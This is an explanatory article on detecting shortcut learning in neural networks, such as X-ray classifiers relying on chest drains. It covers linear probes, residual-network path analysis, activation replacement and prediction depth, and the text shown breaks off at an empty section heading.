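# Detecting shortcut learning in neural networks with layer-wise probes

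## What shortcuts are and what a probe measures

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine learning model bases its predictions on a cue that accompanies the right answer in its training data but is not part of the task. The model does well only when the cue accompanies the right answer. Researchers have found shortcut learning in image recognition, language processing and programs that learn to play games. It is a particular worry in medicine, because a model can pass its tests by relying on the cue and then miss the disease in patients without that cue.

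A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers and passes the result on. The first layer receives the pixels of an image, and the last outputs a probability for each possible answer. Training adjusts the weights inside the layers until the outputs match the labels on a large set of examples, but it does not specify which properties of the image the network should use. Layer-wise probes are small classifiers that a researcher fits to the output of each intermediate layer to find out what information can be read from it.

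### Rules that pass the test

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) united many scattered examples under one definition and built a toy case to illustrate the mechanism. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted shape, because it had learned to classify by position and ignore shape.

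At least three rules solve the original task. A network can classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules give the right answers on images of the same kind, so no test on such images can distinguish them. Geirhos and colleagues therefore sort decision rules by the tests they pass. Some rules work only on the training images, which is ordinary overfitting. A shortcut also works on new images from the same source and fails only on images that differ systematically from the training data. The intended rule works on those images too.

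Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" for the rule. Other researchers use it for the cue the rule relies on, and contrast it with the core feature, which is part of the task and still predicts the label when the cue is gone. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) asked why a network would rely on the cue instead of the core feature. They distinguish predictivity (how reliably a feature indicates the label) from availability (how easily the network can extract it). In their artificial data, a core feature indicated the right class 90% of the time and a shortcut did so less often, but they scaled up the shortcut's contribution to the input. With enough scaling, the networks relied on the shortcut more than an optimal classifier would, and could even rely on it more than on the core feature. Deeper networks showed more of this bias, and linear models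 showed very little. The effect also appeared in simple pictures of a circle and a square whose colours encoded the two features. A standard image network relied more on the shape that covered more pixels, even when its colour predicted the label less reliably.

### The chest drain

The best-known medical example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. Public X-ray collections contain many images taken after treatment. One such collection, NIH-CXR14, has 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients and was released in collaboration with the US National Institutes of Health.

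In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) tested a DenseNet-121 that another researcher had trained on this collection. A radiologist looked through its mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether a drain was visible, and the team scored the network on each group separately.

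They reported the scores as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the model scores a random image with the disease higher than a random image without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network reached 0.87 on pneumothorax overall, 0.94 on the cases with drains and 0.77 on the cases without. Positive predictive value, the share of positive calls that are correct, was 0.90 with drains and 0.60 without. The network did worse on the cases that matter to a doctor, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill and patients with drains have already had treatment.

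The overall figure did not reveal the problem, partly because 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had drains. A model could score well on such a set by detecting drains alone. Suppose that 10% of the images without pneumothorax also show a drain (an invented figure), and that a program outputs 1 for a drain and 0 for none. Among all pairs of one image with pneumothorax and one without, the program ranks 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, correctly and ties on another 26%. A tie counts half, so its AUROC is 0.85, even though it uses no information about the lungs. On pneumothoraces without drains, the same program would do no better than guessing, so the real network's 0.77 suggests that it had learned something besides the drain.

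The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 also does not establish by itself that the network used drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had other reasons to expect better performance on the drained cases, which were more numerous and more accurately labeled. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) gives stronger evidence that a model used drains. Its model gave higher pneumothorax scores to images with drains whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. More accurate labels on the diseased cases would not readily raise the scores of people without the disease.

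These numbers are old, as is the type of network that produced them, but the pattern has turned up repeatedly. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found it in NIH-CXR14 and in a second large collection, CheXpert. With 24,000 training images, one classifier scored 0.81 overall, 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. The pattern is not inevitable, though. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (2021), Seah, Tang and colleagues tested a commercial chest X-ray network on several subgroups, including images with a drain. They found none in which it did worse than on the whole test set by a margin they considered clinically significant.

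All AUROC figures on NIH-CXR14 also warrant caution because software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody verified these labels image by image.

### Ranking and calibration

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score leaves it unchanged, even though a stated risk of 80% becomes 40%. Calibration measures whether the probabilities match how often the disease occurs. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition: a model is perfectly calibrated if, among all cases to which it assigns probability p, a fraction p are positive. To check this, one sorts the predictions into bins and plots each bin's average predicted probability against its observed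 fraction of positive cases. A model is overconfident about a disease if its probabilities are higher than the observed fractions, and underconfident if they are lower.

Shortcuts leave a mark on calibration, and Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, explain why. Ordinary training tends to calibrate a model within each group that it can recognise. Write Y = 1 for disease, G for the group (drain or no drain) and R for the predicted risk. The condition is then

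P(Y = 1 | G = g, R = r) = r for every group g and every score r.

Calibrating a model by group ties each group's scores to how common the disease was in that group during training. Suppose the training data has 100 patients with pneumothorax, 75 of them with drains, and 100 without pneumothorax, 25 of them with drains. Three quarters of the patients with drains have the disease, compared with one quarter of the rest, so a model calibrated by group will give average risks of 75% and 25%. In a setting where half of each group has the disease, those averages will be 25 points too high for patients with drains and 25 points too low for patients without.

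Kina and Petersen trained a DenseNet-121 on CheXpert images in which drains and pneumothorax went together in this 75% proportion. Its AUROC was 0.995 on test images where the drain agreed with the diagnosis. Where the two disagreed (pneumothorax without a drain, or a drain without pneumothorax), it was 0.226, far below chance, so the model mostly ranked healthy patients above sick ones. They then rescaled the scores separately for patients with and without drains, as if the disease had been equally common in both groups, and AUROC came to 0.73 on both sets of images. Rescaling cannot add information about the lungs, so the network's output must already have carried a signal of the disease as well as a signal of the drain. The exact values deserve little weight, because the test set held only 100 images and another network had supplied the drain labels, but the increase from 0.226 to 0.73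 is large.

A network's layers can thus extract a core feature that its final score doesn't reveal. Finding such a feature, or the cue itself, requires examining the layers.

### The linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed a simple instrument for this. Take a trained network, pass an image through it and stop at layer k. The layer's output is a list of numbers h, its features. The probe turns them into a prediction:

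f(h) = softmax(W h + b)

W has a row of weights for each class and b has an offset for each class, so W h + b gives each class a score equal to a weighted sum of the features plus its offset. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Fitting the probe means choosing W and b to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average negative log probability that the probe gives to the correct class. Each layer has its own W and b.

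Training a probe must not change the network. Neural networks learn from gradients, which are correction signals that flow backwards from the error through the layers. Alain and Bengio block the probe's gradients where it attaches to the network, because otherwise the layer being measured would adapt to the probe. They compare probes to thermometers placed at many points at once.

Fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so the fit cannot get stuck in a false minimum, and a poor result reflects the features rather than an unlucky run. A linear probe also adds little computation of its own. A probe with several layers loses the convexity and might compute an answer that the network had not yet computed at that depth.

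The main practical obstacle to probing is the size of the layers. Some early layers of Inception v3, which Alain and Bengio studied, output a few million numbers per image, and a single probe on them would take up gigabytes. Image networks arrange their features in channels, each a small grid of values that records how strongly a pattern appears at each place in the image. For ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, Alain and Bengio pooled each channel into a single number, which reduces a layer with 1,024 channels of 14 by 14 values from 200,704 features to 1,024. For Inception v3, they instead kept 1,000 randomly chosen features. Using fewer features also guards against overfitting, since a large enough probe can fit even random labels, which would make its success meaningless.

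When pooling averages over positions, the probe loses information about where in the image a pattern occurred, and a pattern confined to one corner contributes little to the average. This matters more for a chest drain than for scanner noise, which covers the whole image.

Later work on medical images uses almost the same design. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) attach an average-pooling step and one linear layer at several depths after training the network. Pedersen and colleagues fit 17 such probes to a frozen network and stop when the error on held-out images no longer improves. They keep all images of one patient in the same part of the data so that no probe is tested on a patient it was trained on. Training probes requires modest computation. Alain and Bengio saved the features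 of ResNet-50 to disk and could then process 6,000 training examples a second, compared with about 100 when they ran the network each time.

### What the probes found in ResNet-50

ResNet-50 consists mainly of 16 blocks, each of which adds its own result to a copy of its input. The path that carries the copy is called a skip connection or sometimes a shortcut, but it is unrelated to shortcut learning. Alain and Bengio took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and fitted a probe at the input and after every block. The probes' error on held-out images fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 after the last block.

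| Position of the probe | Features per image after pooling | Probe error, first to last block |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 0.99 |
| Blocks 1–3 | 256 | 0.94 to 0.88 |
| Blocks 4–7 | 512 | 0.87 to 0.76 |
| Blocks 8–13 | 1,024 | 0.77 to 0.51 |
| Blocks 14–16 | 2,048 | 0.41 to 0.31 |

The errors at the two ends of this range are not strictly comparable. At the input, pooling leaves three numbers, one for each colour channel, which are not enough to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. At the last block, the probe gets 2,048. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the larger number of features. But the error also falls steadily where the number of features stays constant, most clearly between blocks 8 and 13, so depth has an effect of its own. The error rises only once, from 0.76 to 0.77 between blocks 7 and 8.

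The training objective applies only to the network's final output, so whatever a linear classifier can read from the intermediate layers is a by-product of training.

A successful probe does not show that the network learned the feature, because random transformations can make a label easier to read. Alain and Bengio also put probes on a small network for recognising handwritten digits before training, when its weights were random. The probes' error still dropped from 8% to 2% along the layers. Showing that the network learned the feature requires comparing the probe with one on the same network before training.

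### Why readability can rise when information cannot

The falling error looks paradoxical at first. Each layer computes its output from the output of the layer before and has no other access to the image. Information theory has a theorem for this situation, the data processing inequality. If X is the image, Y its label and t any computation, then

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I is the mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. No layer can hold more information about the label than the pixels did, and later layers may well hold less.

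A linear probe measures how well a linear classifier can predict the label from a layer's output, and this can improve even when the layer loses information. For example, suppose a label is 1 when exactly one of two switches is on. The switches determine the label completely, but no weighted sum of the two with a cut-off gets all four combinations right. If a layer then computes the absolute difference between the switches, a cut-off at one half separates the classes perfectly, although the layer's output no longer shows which switch was on.

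Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, formalized the idea of information that a limited observer can use. Given a family V of predictors available to the observer, the V-information that X gives about Y is the difference in average loss between the best predictor in V without X and the best one with it. If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information and the data processing inequality holds. If V is limited, processing can create usable information. Their example is an encrypted message, which contains everything the plain text does but is useless to a reader who cannot break the code. Decryption makes the message readable without adding any mutual information.

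A linear probe fits this scheme with V as the set of linear classifiers, and its loss estimates how much information about the label such a classifier can use at that depth. A failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent. The layer may encode the drain in a form that only later layers make linear, or pooling may have averaged it away. A probe that succeeds on new images shows that the information is present.

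### Probes for the task and probes for the cue

The probes described so far are task probes, which predict the label that the network itself learned to predict. Alain and Bengio noted that one could also fit a probe to other labels, to test whether any layer contains information about a chosen factor. A cue probe does this for a suspected shortcut, such as the drain, the scanner or the hospital. It requires images labelled for the cue, and most medical collections lack those labels.

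When a cue and a disease usually appear together, a probe for one can score well by using features of the other. If most images of pneumothorax in a dataset also show a chest drain, a task probe can predict the disease from the drain, and a cue probe can predict the drain from the collapsed lung. A high score is much stronger evidence that a probe detects its intended target on images in which cue and disease vary independently.

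A researcher who suspects a shortcut can use a cue probe at each layer to test whether the network encodes the cue. To study the depth at which the answer forms, the researcher can use task probes, which show where in the network the diagnosis becomes readable and how that changes when a shortcut is available. Task probes can also expose layers that contribute nothing. Alain and Bengio used them to find that half of a 128-layer network was idle because a long skip connection bypassed it.

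Neither kind of probe can show whether the network uses the cue, because a layer can carry information that never affects the output. The network uses a cue if changing the cue changes the prediction. To test this for the drain, one would edit it out of an X-ray without altering the lungs and check whether the pneumothorax score changes.

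## A skip connection that leaves half a network unused

Alain and Bengio designed the network with the unused half to fail. It had 128 fully connected layers of 128 units each, and they trained it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In a fully connected layer, every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. Fully connected networks this deep rarely train, usually because the gradient shrinks as it passes back through the layers and hardly any of it reaches the early ones.

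They then added a skip connection that bypassed the first half of the network, and ordinary training worked. They had guessed that the second half would become useful first, but did not know whether the first half would follow. Their probes showed that it did not. The first half's weights were not zero, but no useful signal passed through it. This could not be seen in the training loss, which measures only the final output, because the second half could produce good outputs from the skip connection alone.

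A failed probe is stronger evidence of missing information here than usual, because a linear probe can classify most MNIST digits from the raw pixels. If a probe can't classify the digits from a layer in the unused first half, the layers before it have lost or scrambled information that the probe could use at the input. The published results stop at 2,000 training batches, so longer training might still have brought the first half into use.

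The idle half results from a bypass built into the architecture, not from a learned shortcut. A network can have an idle half and still classify digits by their shape, or it can learn to diagnose a collapsed lung from a chest drain without having any skip connections. A low training loss can hide either problem. Skip connections also make learned shortcuts harder to find, because they can carry a cue past layers that don't use it.

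### What a residual block does to a probe

Most modern image networks contain many short skip connections instead of one long one. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) introduced the residual block, the kind that makes up ResNet-50. It turns its input x into

x + r(x).

The branch r consists of a few layers with weights. If a block has nothing useful to add, training only needs to push r(x) towards zero, which is easier than learning weights that copy x.

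In a row of such blocks, the additions accumulate. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016) expresses the features at a deep block L as the features at any shallower block l plus the outputs of all the branches in between:

x_L = x_l + r_l(x_l) + … + r_{L−1}(x_{L−1}).

Suppose a cue probe with weights w can read the drain at block l. At a later block L, the same weights give w·x_l plus whatever the branches between them have added in that direction. If they have added nothing, the reading stays the same. To erase the cue, a branch would have to output its negative, which Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) argue in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* should be at least as hard to learn as copying. A cue that the network extracts early will therefore tend to stay readable, so a flat cue-probe curve is not evidence that any later layer uses it.

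Real networks don't carry features quite this faithfully. The original block applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, after the addition. *Exploiting deep residual networks for human action recognition from skeletal data* (2018) points out that this prevents the signal from passing directly between arbitrary blocks. But the effect is limited. After one ReLU, a feature is not negative, so the next ReLU leaves it unchanged if the branch adds nothing to it.

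The skip path is altered more heavily where the number of channels or the size of the image grid changes, because a plain copy no longer fits and a learned projection has to replace it. According to *Improved Residual Networks for Image and Video Recognition* (2020), a ResNet usually has four of these projections, one at the start of each stage (a run of blocks with the same dimensions). A projection can weaken or drop a cue, so the sum above strictly holds only within a stage.

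### A readable cue with weight zero

In an invented example, a network has two features and two residual blocks. The lung feature starts at 0.5 if the lung has collapsed and at −0.5 if it has not. The drain feature is 1 if the patient has a drain and −1 if not. The branch of each block outputs a copy of the lung feature and zero for the drain, so each block doubles the lung feature and leaves the drain feature unchanged. For a patient with a collapsed lung and no drain, the pair goes from (0.5, −1) to (1, −1) to (2, −1). A cue probe can read the drain perfectly at all three depths.

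The final classifier multiplies the two features by their weights and adds the results to get a score, which it converts into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)). The lung feature has weight 1 in both networks. The drain feature has weight 0 in Network A and 4 in Network B.

| Patient | Final features (lung, drain) | Risk in network A | Risk in network B |
|---|---|---|---|
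| Collapsed lung, drain | (2, 1) | 0.88 | 0.998 |
| Collapsed lung, no drain | (2, −1) | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Healthy lung, drain | (−2, 1) | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Healthy lung, no drain | (−2, −1) | 0.12 | 0.002 |

If every training patient with a collapsed lung has a drain and no healthy patient does, the training data contain only the top and bottom rows, and both networks classify them correctly. In the other two rows, Network B misses the collapsed lung in the untreated patient and raises a false alarm for the healthy patient with a drain. The two networks have identical layers up to the classifier, so any probe fitted to those layers, whether for the drain or for the disease, gives the same result in both.

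Inspecting only the classifier's weights can miss a shortcut, as a third network shows. In network C, the weights are 1 and 0, as in A, but the branch of the second block outputs the lung feature plus four times the drain feature. For the untreated patient, this branch receives (1, −1) and outputs 1 − 4 = −3 for the lung. The final lung feature is 1 − 3 = −2, and the risk is 0.12. Network C makes the same predictions as B for all four patients and relies on the same shortcut, but through a different path. Its classifier gives the drain feature no weight, but the second block has already added that feature to the lung feature.

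### Collections of short paths

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied such paths. Written out, the output of two residual blocks is

x + r₁(x) + r₂(x + r₁(x)).

Data can skip both branches, pass through either one, or pass through both, which makes four paths. Each further block doubles the number, so n blocks have 2ⁿ paths. Most paths are of medium length. In a network of 54 blocks, more than 95% of them go through 19 to 35 branches.

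Veit and colleagues tested how much the paths depend on each other by deleting parts of trained networks without retraining them. They compared a 54-block residual network with a 15-layer version of VGG, an image network without skip connections, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Deleting any one layer of VGG reduced its accuracy to chance, while deleting one branch of the residual network made no noticeable difference unless the branch belonged to a block that shrinks the image grid. Even then, the drop in accuracy was modest. A 66-block residual network trained on ImageNet behaved similarly.

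Deleting more branches raised the error smoothly, from about 0.06 in the intact network to around 0.2 with ten of the 54 branches gone. Veit and colleagues nevertheless describe this as a slight drop in performance. Deleting 20 branches caused severe damage. They explain the pattern by counting paths. When d of n branches are gone, the share of paths through x branches that remain is C(n − d, x)/C(n, x), where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x items from n. By this formula, deleting ten of 54 branches leaves 34% of the paths through five branches but only 1.5% of those through 17.

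Short paths also dominated training. Veit and colleagues sent gradients back along single paths and found that gradient size fell roughly exponentially with the number of branches on the path. Nearly all the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 branches, which make up 0.45% of the total. They then trained a network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active in each batch, which kept paths to about these lengths. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the network trained with all blocks active, but the difference was not statistically significant.

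Because of the skip connections, a feature that a probe reads after block 40 may have passed through only one or two branches, so the block number is only an upper limit on how much computation produced the feature. The deletion results also show that removing one branch can't establish that the network ignores a shortcut cue. The predictions may stay the same because other paths can carry the cue to the classifier.

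### Later work on the path view

Some researchers objected from the start to the idea that the paths form an ensemble, a group of models whose outputs combine into one prediction. A reviewer for the NeurIPS conference noted that the expansion into paths is exact only if the branches are linear. Otherwise, the term r₂(x + r₁(x)) does not split into one part for x and another for r₁(x). Greff and colleagues proposed a different explanation for the deletion results, in which the blocks within a stage all estimate the same features and each refines the estimate a little, so losing one block only makes the estimate somewhat less precise. They checked this on 5,000 images with a 50-layer ResNet. In its first three stages, the intermediate features matched the stage's final features on average, and the spread of the differences shrank from block to block.

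*Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2017) found that in two ResNet variants without learned projections on the skip path, dropping the first block was catastrophic, while most later blocks could each be dropped with little effect. In a standard 54-block ResNet, no single deletion had a drastic effect. The paper concluded that early layers build new features and later blocks mostly refine them. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (Littwin and Wolf, 2016) showed that the ensemble begins with mostly short paths and becomes deeper as training proceeds.

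Formal support came much later. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, multiplied every branch by a number λ and expanded the network in powers of λ:

x + λ Σ rᵢ(x) + λ² Σ rⱼ′(x) rᵢ(x) + …

The first sum has one term for each branch. The second has one for each pair of branches and uses the later branch's derivative, rⱼ′, which measures how that branch responds to a small change in its input. Adding blocks adds terms, which supports the idea of an ensemble that grows with depth. Dherin and Munn also point out that the analogy is inexact, because the paths share weights and so are not independent models.

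Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do ResNets Route?*, dispute that paths make separate contributions. They switched the branches of two trained networks on and off in every combination, which gave 256 combinations for the eight blocks of ResNet-18 and 65,536 for the 16 blocks of ResNet-34. If each combination contributed separately to the answer, the average of their outputs should match the full network's prediction, but it picked the same class for only 0.6% of images in ResNet-18 and 2.5% in ResNet-34.

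Yan and colleagues then measured how strongly branches act together. For two branches, the interaction is the score with both on, minus the score with each one on alone, plus the score with neither, and the same calculation extends to larger groups. Groups of five branches had the most interaction in ResNet-18, and groups of ten had the most in ResNet-34. Shrinking the branches shifted the interactions towards smaller groups, as an expansion in λ would suggest, but also changed the network's predictions. At half scale, ResNet-18's prediction matched the original on only 5.2% of images.

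This weakens the view that paths contribute independently, but the deletion results still hold. The networks that Yan and colleagues studied have far fewer blocks than those of Veit and colleagues, and switching off half of eight branches disturbs a network much more than removing one of 54. In shortcut detection, the measured effect of one path depends on which other paths are active.

### Segmentation networks

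A segmentation network labels every pixel of an image, for example as tumour or healthy tissue. Many medical ones follow U-Net, in which an encoder shrinks the image grid step by step while extracting features, and a decoder enlarges it again to produce the labels. The narrowest point between them is the bottleneck. Shrinking loses fine detail, so long skip connections carry features from the encoder straight to the decoder layers of matching resolution. In *Development of Skip Connection in Deep Neural Networks for Computer Vision*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) count a skip connection as long if it crosses at least three convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image.

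Long skip connections go around the bottleneck, so the decoder may receive a cue that a probe at the bottleneck fails to detect, even though everything seems to pass through that point. *The Importance of Skip Connections in Biomedical Image Segmentation* (Drozdzal, Vorontsov and colleagues, 2016) describes a network with an input of 512 by 512 pixels and a bottleneck of 32 by 32 positions, so each position stands for a patch of 16 by 16 pixels. The network might lose a thin line or a small marker in the encoder and still deliver it to the decoder at higher resolution through a skip connection. This follows from the architecture; Drozdzal and colleagues did not fit any probes.

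One study examined which layers learn, using 30 electron microscope images of a fruit fly larva's nerve cord, 25 for training and five for validation. The networks combined long skip connections with short ones around individual blocks, as in a ResNet. At full depth, a network needed at least one of the two kinds to train.

| Skip connections | Training loss | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short | 0.163 | 0.162 |
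| Short only | 0.188 | 0.202 |
| Long only | 0.205 | 0.188 |

The small differences between these losses are weak evidence because they come from only five validation images. The weight changes are more informative. Drozdzal and colleagues plotted the average change in each layer's weights during training. With short skip connections, the changes spread over the whole network. In a deep network with only long ones, layers near the input and output changed, but those around the bottleneck hardly did. The long connections gave the gradient a route to the outer layers but bypassed the middle. In a shallower network, every layer received enough updates without short connections, and adding them made performance worse.

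The barely trained bottleneck resembles the unused half of the MNIST network, but small weight changes do not prove that a layer is useless. Even random layers can make a label easier to read, so the bottleneck may still pass on useful information.

### Where to place the probes

In a residual block, a researcher can attach probes to the skip path that carries x, to the branch r(x) and to their sum. A cue probe on the skip path shows whether the cue was present before the block, one on the branch shows whether the block's own output contains it, and one on the sum shows whether the next block receives it. Alain and Bengio placed their ResNet-50 probes after each addition, so researchers cannot tell from those probes alone whether a block computed a cue or passed it along.

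The sum can also hide a cue that is present in both parts. If the skip path carries 1 for a drain and −1 for no drain while the branch outputs the opposite, the sum is zero for every image, so a probe on the sum will fail even though probes on the two parts succeed. Whether this can happen in a segmentation network depends on how it merges features. The networks of Drozdzal and colleagues add the features from long skip connections to those of the decoder, so cancellation is possible. U-Net concatenates the two sets, so a linear probe on the merged layer can fit the training images at least as well as a probe on either set, since it can give the other set zero weight. A thorough search in a network with long skip connections needs cue probes at the bottleneck, on each long skip connection and after each merge.

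The network's final classifier can also serve as a probe. Jastrzębski and colleagues attached it directly after each block in the last stage and found that accuracy rose very gradually from block to block. A newly fitted probe uses the best weights it can find for predicting a label, whereas the final classifier shows what the network's existing weights would predict from the features at that depth. In the invented example, the classifier would distinguish network A from network B after the first block, because adding a drain leaves A's score unchanged and raises B's by 8. It would not detect the drain at this point in network C, where the drain enters the lung feature only in the second block.

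### Replacing the activations of a path

A researcher can test whether a path transmits a cue's influence by changing the activations (the numbers that pass along it) and watching the prediction. The test needs two versions of an X-ray that are identical except that one shows a drain. The researcher runs both through the network and records the path's activations for the version with the drain. Then the researcher reruns the version without the drain, replacing that path's activations with the recorded ones and letting the rest of the network compute as usual. If the pneumothorax score rises, the path carries some of the drain's influence on the prediction.

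On the untreated patient, this test distinguishes networks B and C, which make identical predictions. The skip path into the second block normally carries (1, −1). The test replaces this with (1, 1), the value from the version with a drain, and leaves the branch's input unchanged.

| Replaced in the second block | Risk in network B | Risk in network C |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Skip path | 0.998 | 0.12 |
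| Branch | 0.12 | 0.998 |

Information about the drain reaches the classifier through the skip path in network B and through the branch in network C. The branch in C outputs 5 for the lung with a drain and −3 for the lung without one. Cue probes on the features before and after the block would detect the drain perfectly in both networks.

Deleting a branch, as Veit and colleagues and Yan and colleagues did, requires no second image, but it removes everything the branch contributes, including its information about the lung. In network C, deleting the second branch raises the untreated patient's risk from 0.12 to 0.73, although this result alone would not show that the drain was the reason. Deletion can also produce features unlike any that the later layers received in training. Replacement keeps each path's values realistic, but the combination may still be unusual. Taking the replacement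 from another X-ray with the same drain status is a useful control, because it shows how far the score moves when only other details differ.

Testing one path at a time can miss a cue that travels along several. Suppose a network predicts pneumothorax if either of two paths carries a signal that a chest drain is present. In an X-ray with a drain, replacing one path's activations with those from a drain-free version of the image doesn't change the prediction, because the other path still carries the signal. The prediction changes only when the researcher replaces both together.

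## Prediction depth: finding the layer where the answer is settled

Prediction depth is the earliest layer at which a nearest-neighbour probe, and every probe after it, agrees with the network's final answer for an image. Unlike replacing activations, it does not require a suspected cue or a pair of images that differ only in that cue. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) introduced it to measure how difficult an image is for a network, and other researchers then used it to look for shortcuts.

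### The algorithm

A nearest-neighbour probe has no weights to fit. It compares the features of a new image with stored features of images whose labels are known. Baldock and colleagues compute the prediction depth of an image in four steps:

1. Run the training images through the finished network and store their features at the input, after selected layers and after the final softmax.
2. Run the new image through the network and record its features at the same places.
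3. At each place, find the 30 training images with the closest features and take their most common label as the probe's answer.
4. Start at the output and move back towards the input for as long as the probes' answers match the network's final answer. The earliest layer reached is the prediction depth.

If the probes agree with the network all the way back to the raw pixels, the depth is 0. The choice of 30 matters little, because the probes' accuracy hardly changed over a wide range of values.

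Suppose a network that detects pneumothorax has eight layers, with a probe at the input and one after each layer. The table gives the probes' answers for three invented images, with P for pneumothorax and H for healthy. The last probe agrees with the network's final answer for all three.

| Image | Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, drain | H | H | P | P | P | P | P | P | P | 2 |
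| Small collapse, no drain | H | H | H | P | H | H | P | P | P | 6 |
| Healthy lung, no drain | H | H | H | H | H | H | H | H | H | 0 |

For the second image, the probe after layer 3 gives the final answer, but the next two probes give the opposite one, so the depth is 6. The third image's depth is harder to interpret. If only a tenth of the stored images show a pneumothorax, almost any image will have mostly healthy neighbours, so a healthy image can get a depth of 0 just because the disease is rare.

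The target in step 4 is the network's own answer, not the correct one, so mistakes also have a prediction depth. This helps in looking for shortcuts, because the aim is to learn how the network reaches its answers, including the wrong ones. The stored features are a practical obstacle because computing them requires the training images, which an outside auditor may not have.

Nearest-neighbour probes also differ from linear ones in what they can detect. A linear probe learns how much weight to give each feature, while a nearest-neighbour probe uses a distance between images that counts all features equally. If a layer encodes the drain in five features out of a thousand, a linear probe may detect it perfectly even though those features barely affect which images are closest. Baldock and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two kinds of probe had similar accuracy, but that work did not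 compare them on individual images.

### From easy images to easy cues

Baldock and colleagues tested the measure on two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and VGG16, and on a fully connected one. Average depth was lowest for Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and rose through SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs. A person would rank the tasks by difficulty in roughly the same order. The depths of individual images agreed well between training runs, and better between the two convolutional networks than between VGG16 and the fully connected one. Answers that settled in earlier layers were more likely to be correct, and the network had usually learned those images earlier in training.

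In another experiment, they gave 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images random labels. Probes in the early layers still tended to place those images in their original classes, because these layers had captured what the images of a class have in common. Only the probes in the later layers, which had memorised the exceptions, predicted the false labels.

Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) built on these findings in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, arguing that a cue damages a network only if it is easier to learn than the core feature. Early layers tend to learn easy features, and they learn them early in training. A harmful shortcut should therefore show up soon after training begins, as a large group of images with low prediction depth. The first premise agrees with Hermann and colleagues' finding that when a cue and a core feature were equally predictive, their networks preferred whichever was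 more available.

Murali and colleagues tested the premise with images that stacked one picture above another. The lower picture was the core feature and the upper one was the cue, and in training the two always had the same label. The researchers ranked the source datasets by mean prediction depth, trained ResNet-18 on each pairing, and then blacked out the upper picture.

| Core feature (mean depth) | Cue (mean depth) | Accuracy without the cue |
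|---|---|---|
| Clothing (3.9) | Photographs (6.8) | 99.0% |
| Clothing (3.9) | Digits (2.2) | 50.8% |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | Photographs (6.8) | 98.3% |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | Digits (2.2) | 50.5% |
| Digits (2.2) | Photographs (6.8) | 99.5% |
| Digits (2.2) | Characters, one class with a white patch (1.1) | 68.8% |

Each task had two classes, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. With both pictures in place, accuracy was at least 98.9% for every pairing, so a normal test would not have distinguished the good networks from the useless ones. The rows with photographs show that blacking out half of an image does not by itself ruin performance. The last row is less clear because its four runs had a spread of about 20 points.

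How easy a cue is to learn depends on the network. Murali and colleagues call a cue harmful to a model if breaking its link with the label in the training data would make the task harder for that model. In their example, a network sorts digits into even and odd, and every even digit has a white patch at the bottom left while every odd digit has one at the bottom right. A fully connected network learns the position of the patch and fails when the patch moves. A Deep Set model processes pieces of the image separately and ignores their order, so it cannot use the position and the patch does not harm it. A low prediction depth in one architecture is therefore not evidence about prediction depth in another.

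### Early peaks in chest X-rays

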